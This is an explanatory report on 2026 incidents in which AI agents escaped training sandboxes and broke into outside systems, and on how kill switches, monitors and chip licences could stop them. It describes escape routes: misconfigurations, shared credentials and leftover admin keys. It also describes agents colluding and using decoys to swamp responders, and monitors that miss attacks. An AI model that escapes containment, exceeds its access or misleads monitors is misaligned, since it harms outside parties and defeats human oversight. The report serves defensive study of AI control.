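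In the 20 September escape at OpenAI, an agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, but its search tool returned nothing useful. The agent then used a configuration error to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged this quickly, but the run failed to stop automatically, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. OpenAI said it would not resume training that model.

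Both of OpenAI's escapes began when an agent got stuck on an assigned task, though nobody had told it to leave the sandbox. Configuration errors contributed to the September escape and to Anthropic's incidents, while the July escape also required previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. Detection was slow in the earlier cases. OpenAI took 11 days to raise the decisive alert after agents regained internet access on 8 July, and Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest breach. Detection was much faster in September, which suggests that OpenAI's new monitoring helped, even though the barrier failed again.

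### OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

OpenAI's policy of training frontier models without live internet access also covers most of its evaluations. The company has built what it calls an offline world, a large collection of stored web pages and simulated applications where agents can practise searching and browsing. OpenAI says it will keep this policy until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not specified those safeguards. Anthropic began restricting internet access for its newest models about two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy, InfoCom reports.

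OpenAI based its new design on the assumption that agents will attack it. The company limits what an agent may use and wants that limit to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*. Code from higher-risk models runs inside virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the cluster. OpenAI has also isolated, restricted or replaced the supporting services that agents can still reach, to make escape through them less likely.

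The separation is incomplete because staff still need connections to services for measurements, logs and identity checks. OpenAI's own attacking agents found flaws in almost all of these services, and each flaw gave limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company has since tightened its network restrictions and informed the suppliers.

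OpenAI has set aside computing power to continue these attacks, known as red-teaming. It has also made them part of the safety cases that determine whether training can proceed, according to its statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The attacking models work on isolated copies of the infrastructure and receive its code and configuration details, so they have more information than a model in training should. They found no easy way to reach the internet unnoticed, but this is reassuring only about today's models. If a training run succeeds, its last checkpoint may be better at hacking than any of the models that tested the sandbox. OpenAI can repeat the tests with newer checkpoints, but each of these needs its own secure sandbox.

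OpenAI has not published the total cost of these measures. In August it wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only figure it gave was the 20% overhead for monitoring. Adler's estimate of the burden applied to a full air gap. OpenAI has kept some connections instead, and each one needs constant checking.

### Poor engineering or a limit of isolation?

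Gary McGraw, a security researcher who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, blames the sandbox, which he told the broadcaster DW was "very badly engineered" (The Indian Express, 2026). He objects when companies describe models as escaping or lying, because he thinks any harm comes from how people built and deployed the models.

Ordinary security practice would have prevented most of OpenAI's containment failures. The company let many jobs share a credential, gave agents access to a server with its own internet connection and ran a hacking test without its best monitoring. Staff who saw warning signs let the work continue. After the July rebuild, agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server.

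OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and an investigator who used the same phrase in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence feared it might be the last. OpenAI concluded that the models' behaviour was as much at fault as the security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Its experiments give this some support. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for customers, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Better instructions could therefore have reduced the danger even in a weak sandbox.

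Those who think isolation has a limit can also point out that agents exploited previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI could not have repaired in advance. McGraw's side has a good answer, which is that competent engineers expect unknown flaws and design systems so that a single flaw doesn't open the whole network. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, the OpenAI security engineer took a similar view, describing sandboxing as harder than it sounds but tractable.

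The September escape is harder to dismiss. It also came from an engineering mistake, but it happened after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its research environment and had moved the model into the offline world. If one wrong setting can still let a model out, isolation works only as long as thousands of researchers keep changing the system without leaving a gap that an increasingly skilled agent can find. Better engineering would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and it remains the easiest improvement to make, but it is too fragile to be the only protection against a model with Critical hacking skill.

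OpenAI has also concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Other safeguards have gaps too. OpenAI tested its newer monitoring by replaying cases in which a model had misbehaved while working inside the company. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, but missed some that OpenAI judged low severity. In one missed case, the model had, without good reason, used its user's account to connect to other machines and tried to enter machines belonging to other employees.

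## What can an AI kill switch turn off?

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff used several kinds of stop, from deleting accounts to halting all use of a model. Each acted on a different part of the system.

Feldgoise and colleagues describe a kill switch by its level, owner and action. The level is the part of the system where the switch acts, from the chips up to the software that lets a model do things online. The owner is whoever has the technical means to use it, and the action is what the owner does. The table applies this scheme to seven points in a developer's systems. The speeds are rough estimates of how long a prepared team would take after the order to stop.

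| What it turns off | Who controls it | How fast it acts | What else stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent session | The team running the agent | Seconds or less | Only that agent's unfinished work | Other agents, and any program the agent has started elsewhere |
| Credentials and tools | Whoever issued them, sometimes an outside company | Seconds to hours, since some keys work until they expire | Every other job that shares them | The agent, with whatever access it still has |
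| Serving of a model | The developer or its cloud provider | Minutes | Work by everyone who uses the model | Copies on other systems, and agents that can switch to another model |
| A training job | The research team or the cluster's operators | Seconds to minutes | Progress since the last checkpoint | Saved checkpoints, and copies already in use |
| A cluster's network | The cluster's operators or the cloud provider | Seconds to minutes | Every job that needs a connection, and often remote monitoring | Computation inside the cluster |
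| A data centre's power | The building's operator | Minutes, including the backup supply | Everything in the building | Copies in other buildings |
| Licensed chips (proposed) | Whoever issues the licences | Up to one licence period | Every job on those chips | Chips without the mechanism |

### Stopping one agent

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions and memory and carries out its commands. In USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen compares the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script. The model can't act if staff stop the harness, but if they stop only the model, the harness may be able to call a different one and continue.

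Companies already sell switches for single agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. It lets an operator halt a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has built a kill switch called Sentry that monitors an agent from a separate processor. By Nvidia's account, it can quarantine the agent within milliseconds of its crossing a boundary, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*. Sentry has some of the independence that chemical engineers want in a shutdown system, because an agent that takes over its own machine doesn't automatically control Sentry.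 But it enforces boundaries that somebody has set beforehand, so it won't catch an agent that does harm with access it legitimately has. Nvidia launched it only on 28 September 2026, as a reference design for other companies to turn into products, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia’s new platform looks to stop AI agents breaking out of control* (2026).

Staff can also take away an agent's access while leaving it running. To do this without affecting other agents, each agent needs its own credentials. Specialists quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* advise companies to give every agent a separate identity from the person who launched it, with permissions specific to its task. At OpenAI, many research jobs shared one credential for the package server, so revoking it would have cut off all of them.

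TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented this year's incidents, and that companies would have gained more from knowing what each agent could access and being able to revoke that access. This is a good argument against relying on a single national switch. But Feldgoise and colleagues use "kill switch" broadly enough to include revoking one system's access, so the article is in effect arguing for smaller kill switches.

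### Stopping a model, a network or a building

A developer can stop serving a model by turning off the machines that answer requests to it. How many people this affects depends on which users the developer can tell apart. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order led to a worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* reports that the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

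The same problem can arise inside a company. If a developer doesn't record which team and task each running copy of a model is for, it can't stop one use without stopping the others. Stopping them all is less disruptive before release, though, because only the developer's own work depends on the model.

Cutting a cluster off from outside networks stops agents from reaching outsiders, but computation inside the cluster continues. Agents could still attack the cluster itself, as OpenAI's did on 19 July. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists limits on the connections between chips among the controls for data centres. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so slow connections would severely slow training while barely affecting a small job on a few chips.

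A power cut is the bluntest of these stops. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, quoted in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial". Data centres have backup systems that protect their work during an outage (The Indian Express, *What is a kill switch*, 2026), so the operator has to turn those off as well. A sudden cut also erases the machines' working memory, which may hold the best evidence of what an agent was doing. If there is time, staff can instead stop the agent by freezing its virtual machine, and keep the evidence by saving the virtual machine's memory to disk.

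### Halting a training run

In a large training run, thousands of chips each process part of a batch of data. They pool the corrections they calculate, update the weights and start on the next batch. To halt the run in an orderly way, engineers let the chips finish the current batch, save a checkpoint and release the machines. For the run to resume exactly where it stopped, the checkpoint must contain the weights, the running averages that the training software uses to decide how far to adjust each weight, and a record of which data the model has already seen.

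Engineers also have to turn off automatic recovery. Hardware fails often in a cluster of this size, so the software that manages a run commonly restarts it from the latest checkpoint without human approval. If somebody cuts the power to some of the machines, the software may treat this as another hardware failure and restart the run on spare ones. A halted run shouldn't restart itself, just as a chemical plant's shutdown device shouldn't reset itself.

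An emergency halt loses whatever work the chips have done since the last checkpoint. If engineers save a checkpoint every T hours and the emergency is equally likely to come at any moment, the average loss is T/2 hours of work. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, both invented figures, and saves a checkpoint every hour. The average loss is then half an hour of computing, or $100,000.

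Leaving the same chips idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million. The company can avoid much of this cost by giving the chips other work, such as safety tests, unless it stopped because the cluster was insecure. A pause therefore loses little work, but the delay may still be expensive. Checkpoints also let engineers undo training. If a badly designed task has taught a model to cheat, they can correct the task and resume from a checkpoint saved before the problem began, though they must repeat the training done since then.

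Halting reinforcement learning requires stopping more than the machines that adjust the model's weights. Other machines run agents that attempt tasks, and the scores from those attempts guide the adjustments. If engineers stop only the machines that adjust the weights, the model stops learning, but its agents may keep acting until their tasks end. A full halt also has to stop the sandboxes where the agents work, and it can't undo anything the agents have already done outside them.

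Halting a training run also doesn't affect copies of the weights that are already in use, because they run as separate jobs, often on different machines. When a company halts a run, its evaluators may be testing last week's checkpoint while its programmers work with last month's. OpenAI missed one such checkpoint in its first round of shutdowns after the Hugging Face attack.

### Chips that need a licence

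All the stops described above require access to the machines. A stop built into the chip could also work on hardware that a smuggler has taken abroad. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes doing this with an operating licence. A security module on each chip would check for a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator has to renew periodically, and would block the chip from operating if the key had lapsed.

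The licence lapses by default because an order to switch off might never arrive. A stolen chip may be in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection, as Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains. Petrie therefore proposes a dead man's switch, which acts when a signal stops coming. His design puts thousands of small security circuits on each chip, and each circuit works as follows:

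1. When the chip powers on, the circuit's usage allowance is zero, and the part of the chip that it controls does not work.
2. The circuit generates a long random number, which the chip's owner passes on to the body that issues licences.
3. The issuer signs the number with a secret key and returns the result, which is the licence.
4. The circuit checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the circuit increases its allowance.
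5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the circuit again blocks its part of the chip.

An owner can't reuse an old licence, because the random number is different each time. A thief can't extract the secret key from the chip either, because the chip holds only the public key, which can check signatures but not produce them.

The shorter the licence, the faster the switch acts. Suppose chips in constant use need a new licence every day, with renewals spread evenly over the 24 hours. If the issuer stops renewing, the chips shut down after 12 hours on average. OpenAI's agents took about that long to spread through Hugging Face's clusters. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggested to Hall that chips could require a message every minute, which would be fast enough. But then an outage of a few minutes at the issuer could stop every chip under licence.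 Petrie suggests licences valid for days, to leave time to restore a lost connection.

Chip licences are therefore better suited to slow emergencies, such as theft or a forbidden training run, than to an attack in progress. Someone who can reach the building can stop the chips at once by cutting the power. In Petrie's design, the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip powers on, so the chips can't be restarted if the issuer withholds new licences.

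CNAS (2024) notes that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the features needed for licences. iPhones use them to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to check its data-centre chips remotely for signs of compromise. CNAS also reports that in November 2023, researchers from the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security showed that the security module of an Intel processor could help prevent unauthorised use of an AI model.

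These features lack protection against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms could add this protection in 18 months to four years. In the meantime, they could put a basic licence into the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. A later generation of chips could show permanent traces of tampering for inspectors to find, and further hardening would reduce the need for inspections.

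American legislators have so far chosen to track chips rather than disable them. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March did not require remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch.

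The Fund explains that a chip's owner could verify the chip's location to within about 50 miles by timing how long a signal takes to travel, and that this needs only a software update. This tracking would also help with a shutdown, since nobody can cut the power to chips without knowing where they are.

### Tampering, older chips and misuse

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem. Petrie proposes putting so many circuits on a chip that nobody could disable them all. The attacker would have to get past every circuit without damaging the ordinary logic beside it, whereas someone attacking a computer network has to succeed only once. If an attacker can safely disable a circuit 99.9% of the time, the chance of disabling all the circuits on a chip with 10,000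 of them is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. At 40,000 transistors each, those circuits would take up only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

This calculation treats the circuits as independent, but a flaw in their common design or the theft of the issuer's secret key could defeat all of them together. Petrie therefore recommends combining several designs on each chip, including some that use no cryptography, and using different keys for different batches.

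Older chips are a harder problem because nobody can add circuits to hardware already in use. New designs take years to reach the market and longer to replace old ones. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the lock, the share of computing power without it would fall to half after ten months, a quarter after 20 and about 6% after 40. But owners of older chips could still train any model they can train today, so the lock would mainly restrict larger models that nobody has built yet.

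Nvidia opposes putting kill switches in chips. After China's internet regulator accused it of secretly installing them, the company wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its processors are used in MRI scanners and air-traffic radar, and that they "do not and should not have kill switches". Its security chief argued that kill switches create single points of failure, according to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* adds that kill switches would be a tempting target for hackers and that some governments might use them to shut down projects they dislike.

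Better design deals with only some of these serious worries. CNAS wants licences mainly for data-centre chips, which would exempt most medical and consumer equipment. It also rejects secret controls, and its later paper, CNAS (2024), cites Apple's Secure Enclave as an example of a hardware control that puts the customer's security and privacy first. Petrie proposes guarding against lost or stolen keys by keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence.

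Requiring more parties to sign makes unauthorised use harder, but it also makes an unjustified shutdown easier, because fewer refusals are needed to stop the chips. If k of n parties must sign, n − k + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing. When three of five must sign, a thief needs three keys and a shutdown takes three refusals. When all five must sign, a thief needs every key, but any one party can turn off all the chips.

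### A pause button for training

Some proposals would use such chips to stop a whole category of training. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a Compute Pause Button, a system for temporarily halting all training above a set amount of computing power. It has technical, tracing and legal parts. The technical part includes chip licences, caps on the number of operations, and fixed sets, which limit how many chips a buyer can link into a larger machine. The Center for Data Innovation, in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024), considers fixed sets much narrower and less controversial than licences.

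The tracing part consists of a global chip register and checks on who buys chips. The legal part includes export controls and production quotas. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the three parts to the legs of a tripod, because the system would probably fail if any one were missing. Without the register, for instance, a developer could train on chips that no inspector knew about.

Such a system would have to act quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two limits that often appear in regulatory proposals, 10^20 operations per second for a cluster and 10^25 operations for a training run. A cluster at the first limit, running at full speed, would reach the second in

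10^25 ÷ 10^20 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

At 40% of full speed, the run would take about three days. An inspector who read monthly reports would find out long after it had finished, so the button would need an automatic cap or a licence that the developer must obtain beforehand.

Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a limit on compute because capability tests can miss unforeseen dangers. They suggest lowering the limit as more efficient training lets models reach a given level of ability with less compute. They concede that some of the hardware is not ready and that governments may not be willing. No developer or government could use the pause button today, because it is still only a design.

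### Choosing a stop for one incident

Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that anyone about to order a shutdown ask where the incident is coming from, which stop would end it with the least disruption, who is responsible for that stop, and how people will verify that it worked.

In a hypothetical case, a developer is running 500 agents in a hacking test when its monitoring shows that one of them is logged in to another company's server. The agent left the sandbox through an internal package server and logged in with a password it found online.

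Ending that one session takes seconds and loses a single test result. It wouldn't stop a program the agent may have started on the outside server, or other agents it may have told about the way out, as happened at OpenAI. Revoking the password would shut out every agent that uses it, but only the outside company can do that, and the developer has to reach someone there first. The developer can itself block the package server's outgoing connection with one change to the network. This stops all 500 agents from using that route, including any that staff have not yet identified, but other jobs can't install new software while the connection is blocked.

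The least disruptive response that works is probably for staff to block the package server first, then freeze the agent's session, and ask the outside company to revoke the password and search its server for programs left there. Staff have to close every route from the agents to the outside system, because an agent could find and use any route left open. If staff can't tell which agents took part or how many routes exist, they should stop the whole test, but they still have no reason to cut the building's power or halt unrelated training. To verify the result, they can check traffic records that the agents could not have altered, and the outside company can check its own records.

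If the agent has copied itself elsewhere, the response depends on what it copied. It may have copied only a harness, which runs on an outside machine and calls the developer's model over the internet. Nguyen estimates that a harness needs just 20 to 30 lines of code. The developer can refuse the harness's requests or, if it can't identify them, take the model out of service. But the harness might switch to another company's model, so stopping the agent for good may require help from that company or from whoever runs the outside machine.

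A copy of the weights outside the company is worse, because the developer's switches can't stop it. Someone has to find the machines it runs on, and only their operators can shut it down. A cap on outgoing traffic can give staff time to interrupt a transfer before a complete copy leaves the company's machines. One terabyte of weights, an invented but plausible size, would take about 2.2 hours to send at a gigabit per second and more than nine days at ten megabits per second.

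### No single plug

Critics of kill switches object that an AI system can't be turned off from a single place. A popular model runs in many data centres, often in several countries, and AI also runs on phones, laptops and private networks. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody has a list of the copies. Vermeer thinks a worldwide stop would be almost impossible, and Nguyen concludes that the only guaranteed method is to shut down the whole internet. Shutting down the internet would still not stop a copy on an offline machine.

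The critics are largely right about models that are already public, but their case is weaker for unreleased ones. An unreleased model normally runs on machines that its developer owns or rents, and the developer's staff also control the harness. Vermeer believes local measures could be enough for the kinds of incident seen so far.

A large company can still lose some of this advantage through poor records. Teams copy checkpoints for tests and experiments, and a shutdown works only on the copies that someone remembers. Developers could reduce the problem by deleting checkpoints they no longer need and recording where each remaining copy is and who can turn it off. Publishing the weights makes these records useless, and a developer that later finds a dangerous ability in the model can't recall the copies.

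## When should the switch fire, and how reliable can it be?

A developer that knows where every copy of a model is running still has to decide when to stop one. That decision comes partway through a process in which a monitor flags activity, an alert reaches staff, and staff check the alert, act on it and confirm that the activity has stopped. Each of these steps failed at least once at OpenAI in 2026.

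| Step | OpenAI's procedure since August 2026 | A failure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Automated monitors examine the model's reasoning and actions | The monitors were not running on the July hacking tests |
| Alert | Severe alerts page staff at any hour | A team saw the agents' message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of it |
| Human check | Staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false | On 27 June staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
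| Action | Staff pause the activity | On 20 September a run failed to stop automatically |
| Confirmation | Tools to find and halt every job of a given type, still in development in August | In July staff at first missed a checkpoint that was still in use |

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI keeps its monitoring affordable by running it in stages. It said on 18 August that small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which examine the full sequence of actions and any available reasoning. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that installing a package, looking up a password and making an outside connection each look ordinary in isolation, which is why the sequence matters.

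OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The alert of 27 June came from agents scanning the research network. Under the new rule, staff could not have called that alarm false, because the scanning was real. But the rule's effect depends largely on what staff count as a false alarm. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan things, and somebody who wants the test to finish could dismiss the alert for that reason.

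The full delay is also longer than the two half-hours. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, observes that the 30-minute window is for checking an alert, and that OpenAI has not published how long it takes to stop an agent after the first alert. On 19 July, that took more than five and a half hours. An hour would have been fast enough to limit the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents took about half a day to spread, but it could be too slow to stop a theft of model weights over a fast connection.

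OpenAI's stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to its post of 26 August. As a step towards this, the company is working on infrastructure that would page staff and end a test if they do not respond within a short time, according to its technical report. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told members of Congress its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". Casar (2026), one of the recipients, dates that letter to 31 August, while The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) gives 2 September. OpenAI apparently had some kind of automatic stop in place by 20 September, but it failed.

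OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, but it does not claim that staff would have halted the test. A day would have been plenty of time to do so. However, the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it.

### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous sessions are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, of which ten are dangerous. If its monitor detects 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will catch nine dangerous sessions a day and raise about 1,000 false alarms. These figures are invented, but the scale is plausible. AI News reports that OpenAI had a monitor review tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents.

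The monitor flags nine dangerous sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged session is dangerous is therefore

9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%, or about one in 112.

An alert would arrive every 86 seconds, day and night. If each took ten minutes to check, the work would require 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Most of the alerts would be false alarms, and after a hundred in a row, the reviewers might well spend less than ten minutes on the next one.

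Stopping every flagged session automatically would avoid the checking, but it would stop about 111 harmless sessions for each dangerous one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much each stop turns off. If a false stop wastes $5 of work, a thousand a day would cost about $1.8 million a year, and preventing one serious break-in could justify that. If each alert halted a whole training cluster, the cluster would hardly ever run. The monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 111,000, less than a hundredth of the rate assumed here, for half of its alerts to be correct while it still detected 90% of the dangerous sessions.

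The same monitor can be good enough for automatic stops in a riskier setting. Suppose it had watched a hacking test with 20,000 agents, 700 of which joined an attack. It would have flagged about 630 attackers and 19 harmless agents, so 97% of its alerts would have been correct. A developer should set the trigger separately for each kind of work, because a single trigger for the whole company would be either too sensitive for routine coding or too slow for a hacking test.

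### Stopping in stages

Graded stops let a developer act on a weak alarm without a full shutdown. Suppose a second, slower automated check dismisses 99% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real ones. Staff then dismiss 90% of the remaining false alarms and 10% of the remaining real ones.

| Point in the chain | Harmless sessions left | Dangerous sessions left | Share that are dangerous | A proportionate response |
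|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 999,990 | 10 | 0.001% | None |
| First monitor raises a flag | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | Hold risky actions for a few minutes |
| Second check agrees | 10 | 8.1 | 45% | Freeze the session and page staff |
| Staff cannot clear it | 1 | 7.3 | 88% | Stop the run and search for related activity |

Staff now get about 18 pages a day instead of 1,009. But each check also misses some dangerous sessions, nearly three of the ten in all. The calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both monitors flag the same harmless behaviour, the second will clear far fewer false alarms.

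Developers can also count alerts across a whole run. A run of 1,000 harmless sessions would produce one false alarm on average, and only about one such run in 270 would produce five or more. Five alerts would therefore be good grounds for freezing the whole run automatically. This rule would suit an incident like the one in July, in which agents worked together, but would miss ten dangerous sessions scattered across ten runs. False alarms may also cluster, because sessions in the same run tend to do similar work.

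OpenAI is moving towards a graded system. Its technical report describes thresholds during RL that would sort misbehaviour into three kinds: the kind that needs immediate containment, the kind staff can correct while training continues, and the kind they can correct before the next run. OpenAI's monitor for customers can stop a single conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* cautions that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work.

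Nobody outside the companies knows how close real monitors come to 90% detection. AI News reports that OpenAI's internal monitor found every incident that staff had reported, and more. That is encouraging, but it doesn't account for incidents that both missed. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Those attacks were designed for the test, so everyday misbehaviour may be easier to catch. Monitoring is also getting harder. In a letter to OpenAI, the US senator Blumenthal (2026) noted that the company had disclosed at Astra's launch that the model was "less monitorable".

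### Two stops that fail together

Suppose an automatic system freezes agents through their sandboxes, a second system cuts off their network, and each fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 uses.

Usually they aren't fully independent. Let q be the failure rate of each stop and β the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting both. Then

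P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)².

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about once in 900 uses. The shared causes account for nearly all of it, so adding more stops of the same kind barely helps:

| Number of stops | All fail together, with no shared causes | All fail together, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
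| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Halving the share of common failures would help much more than a third stop, improving two stops to about one failure in 1,700.

AI developers' systems have several likely shared causes:

- **Credentials.** If the monitor and the switch accept the same administrator's key, an agent that steals the key can disable both.
- **The network.** Alerts and stop commands may travel over the same connections as the agents' own traffic.
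- **The model.** A monitor from the same model family as the agent may have the same blind spots.
- **The records.** Two monitors that read the same log will both miss anything the agent has kept out of it.
- **The staff.** One tired engineer may be responsible for both stops.

An earlier ChatGPT outage had a cause of this kind. According to OpenAI, a routine daily operating system update restarted a network service on many servers at once, which removed their network routes. Restoring everything took 13 hours. If two kill switches had depended on reaching those servers over the network, neither would have worked.

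Anthropic's test results also show that repetition helps little when the misses have a common cause. If each trial had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack, only about one attack in 1,000 would escape all ten trials, but half of the attacks did. A second monitor therefore has to use different evidence or a different method.

Redundant switches don't make up for weak steps earlier in the chain, either. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of dangerous sessions, 99% of alerts reach someone, staff judge 90% of those alerts correctly and the switch works 99% of the time. The chain then succeeds about 79% of the time, and a perfect switch would raise that only to about 80%.

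### Defaults, drills and outside checks

A system is fail-safe if it goes to its safer state when something breaks. The 30-minute rule follows this principle when there is doubt, and so does ending a test when staff don't answer their pagers. A developer could also protect against a failed monitor by letting a sandbox run only while it keeps receiving a fresh signal from the monitor, and freezing it when the signal stops. The dead man's switch in a licensed chip works on the same principle, but the sandbox can freeze in seconds.

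Such a default would have kept the July tests from running without chain-of-thought monitors. Casar says OpenAI has also left unanswered a question about reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. Under this default, disconnecting a monitor would freeze the test, so nobody could do it unnoticed.

The drawback is that work stops whenever the monitor breaks down. If that happens 0.1% of the time, the company loses about 43 minutes a month. That is tolerable, but engineers under deadline pressure may be tempted to bypass the freeze, so the bypass needs its own alarm. Stopping isn't always safest, though, because an agent that loses power halfway through moving a database may leave it damaged. Freezing the agent's virtual machine instead lets staff decide whether to undo the move or finish it.

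Staff find out whether a stop works by practising it. In a full drill, someone starts a harmless job that behaves suspiciously and has the same permissions as a real one, then measures the time until it is confirmed to have stopped. Goryachev writes that an untested shutdown plan is a belief, and that a company should be able to name who may stop an agent outside business hours and when staff last tried it. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software, so it has an interest in a high figure.

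Drills should include weekends. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July, 19 July and 20 September all came on a Saturday or Sunday, and the agents broke into Hugging Face on a Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

No realistic number of drills can confirm a very low failure rate. By the same statistics as for capability tests, a company needs 300 successful drills in a row, or one a day for ten months, to show with 95% confidence that its chain fails less than 1% of the time. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 drills, so a company that claims such a figure is assuming that its stops are independent. A company can test the parts of the chain more often than the whole. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check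 whether its controls still work, along with tripwires based on deception. A typical tripwire of this kind is a fake password, which should produce few false alarms because no legitimate job has a reason to use it.

Outside testers are less likely to share the blind spots of the system's builders. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched. In a similar test of a kill switch, the outsiders would choose which job to stop and when, and would receive traffic records that the agents could not have altered. They would also need to see the procedures. Casar has asked OpenAI about its safeguards and has separately asked Anthropic for its internal rules on when staff must report an incident to the company's leaders.

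### Attacks on the switch and mistaken stops

OpenAI's technical report advises organisations to assume that models may attack the controls, and to add controls that would detect this. Such attacks may happen even if a model would not resist its own shutdown. An agent may disable a monitor because it interferes with a task, and a human intruder may do it on purpose.

An attacker can also leave the switch intact and mislead the people who operate it. Blumenthal writes that agents in the July incident planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider operation. A decoy that sets off an alarm can occupy the responders while other agents continue. With enough decoys, staff cannot clear all the alarms in 30 minutes, and the rule then requires them to pause much harmless work. These pauses are safe in the short run, but they create pressure to relax the rule.

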